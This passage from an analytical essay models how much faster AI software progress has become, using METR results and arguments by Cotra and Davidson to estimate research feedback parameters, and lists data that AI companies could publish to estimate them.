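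Cotra then separates researchers from experiments and gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas equation, so the gain in research labour must be the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, software progress is two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much research labour. If the starting point is METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labour gain of only about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

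The calculation assumes the exponent on labour, so it cannot be used to estimate that exponent. An estimate would require an independent measure of labour, and the available ones differ widely. If software progress became 2.75 times as fast, the exponent would be 0.73 using the fourfold gain from Anthropic's March poll, or 0.41 using the roughly twelvefold gain that Cotra says staff now report informally. Both figures are too high if research compute also grew faster than before.

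The speed-up is better evidence about whether compute is a bottleneck. In the earlier calculation with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of progress on a given amount of compute. A 2.5-fold speed-up in software progress would exceed that limit if AI labour alone produced it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) similarly concludes that the result rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, but not bottlenecks that begin to matter later. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, even this conclusion is weaker, because the researchers had more chips for their experiments.

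### A one-time speed-up or continuing acceleration

Even an exact value of λ would not give r, which also depends on β. Over a longer period, the change in pace, counted in doublings, is

doublings of pace = λ × doublings of input − β × doublings of technology

Suppose that in a year research input rises tenfold, algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold and the growth rate of efficiency doubles. If λ is 0.5, then β is 0.33 and r is about 1.5. If λ is 1, then β is 1.16 and r is about 0.86. The same observations are therefore consistent with r above or below one.

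When AI raises research input only once, the speed-up also fades. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and growth in staff and compute was tripling efficiency every year. AI then multiplies research input by four. The table shows the pace of progress after that, relative to the pace before.

| AI's multiplication of research input | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
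| Stays at 4 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Triples each year (4, 12, 36) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Rises tenfold each year (4, 40, 400) | 2 times | 2.8 times | 3 times |

In the first row, the faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner and progress slows again. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic. Hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the doubled pace, and she thinks the necessary labour gain may already be about tenfold.

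In this example, AI's contribution must grow 1.7-fold each year if r is 2, threefold if r is 1, and ninefold if r is 0.5. A doubled pace that lasted several years would therefore be evidence about r, but only if research input were also measured well.

The scores so far look more like a shift from one steady rate of growth to another than a rate that keeps rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. About a year of scores is too little to show whether the new rate will fall, hold or increase.

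The clearest sign of self-sustaining feedback would be research that kept speeding up while staff and compute stayed constant, because improvements in AI would then be the only source of extra research input. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has kept its compute constant. This is why Davidson, in response to METR's result, now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion after that.

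### What companies would have to report

Outsiders could estimate r much better if companies published four kinds of data, preferably every quarter:

- **Technology:** the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, separately for training and running models. Results for training runs of constant size would show how much progress depends on larger scale.
- **Inputs:** the number of research staff, and the compute used for final training runs, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues ask for similar figures.
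- **AI's contribution to labour:** results from trials in which some randomly chosen projects use the newest AI and others use an older model. This would replace staff members' guesses about work without AI.
- **Broader ability:** performance on research tasks without automatic scoring, to show whether benchmark gains extend to them.

The trials would help estimate λ, because the groups would start with the same technology but have different amounts of effective labour. To estimate β, a company could keep one group's staff, compute and AI model unchanged for a year. If the group doubled the efficiency of its algorithms and its pace fell by 29%, β would be 0.5. The group would have to work without discoveries from the rest of the company, since these would hide some of the slowdown.

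An unplanned change in research input could also serve as the kind of instrument that Erdil and colleagues could not find for Stockfish. In the week after OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But according to OpenAI, researchers moved most of the lost computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The total hardly changed, so the episode could not show how progress responds to a loss of compute.

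Companies already collect some of the necessary data, since METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic before the company redacted them. Annual growth rates for efficiency, staff and each use of compute would be enough for a first estimate of r. A company could publish these rates without describing its algorithms, though they would show competitors how fast it is progressing.
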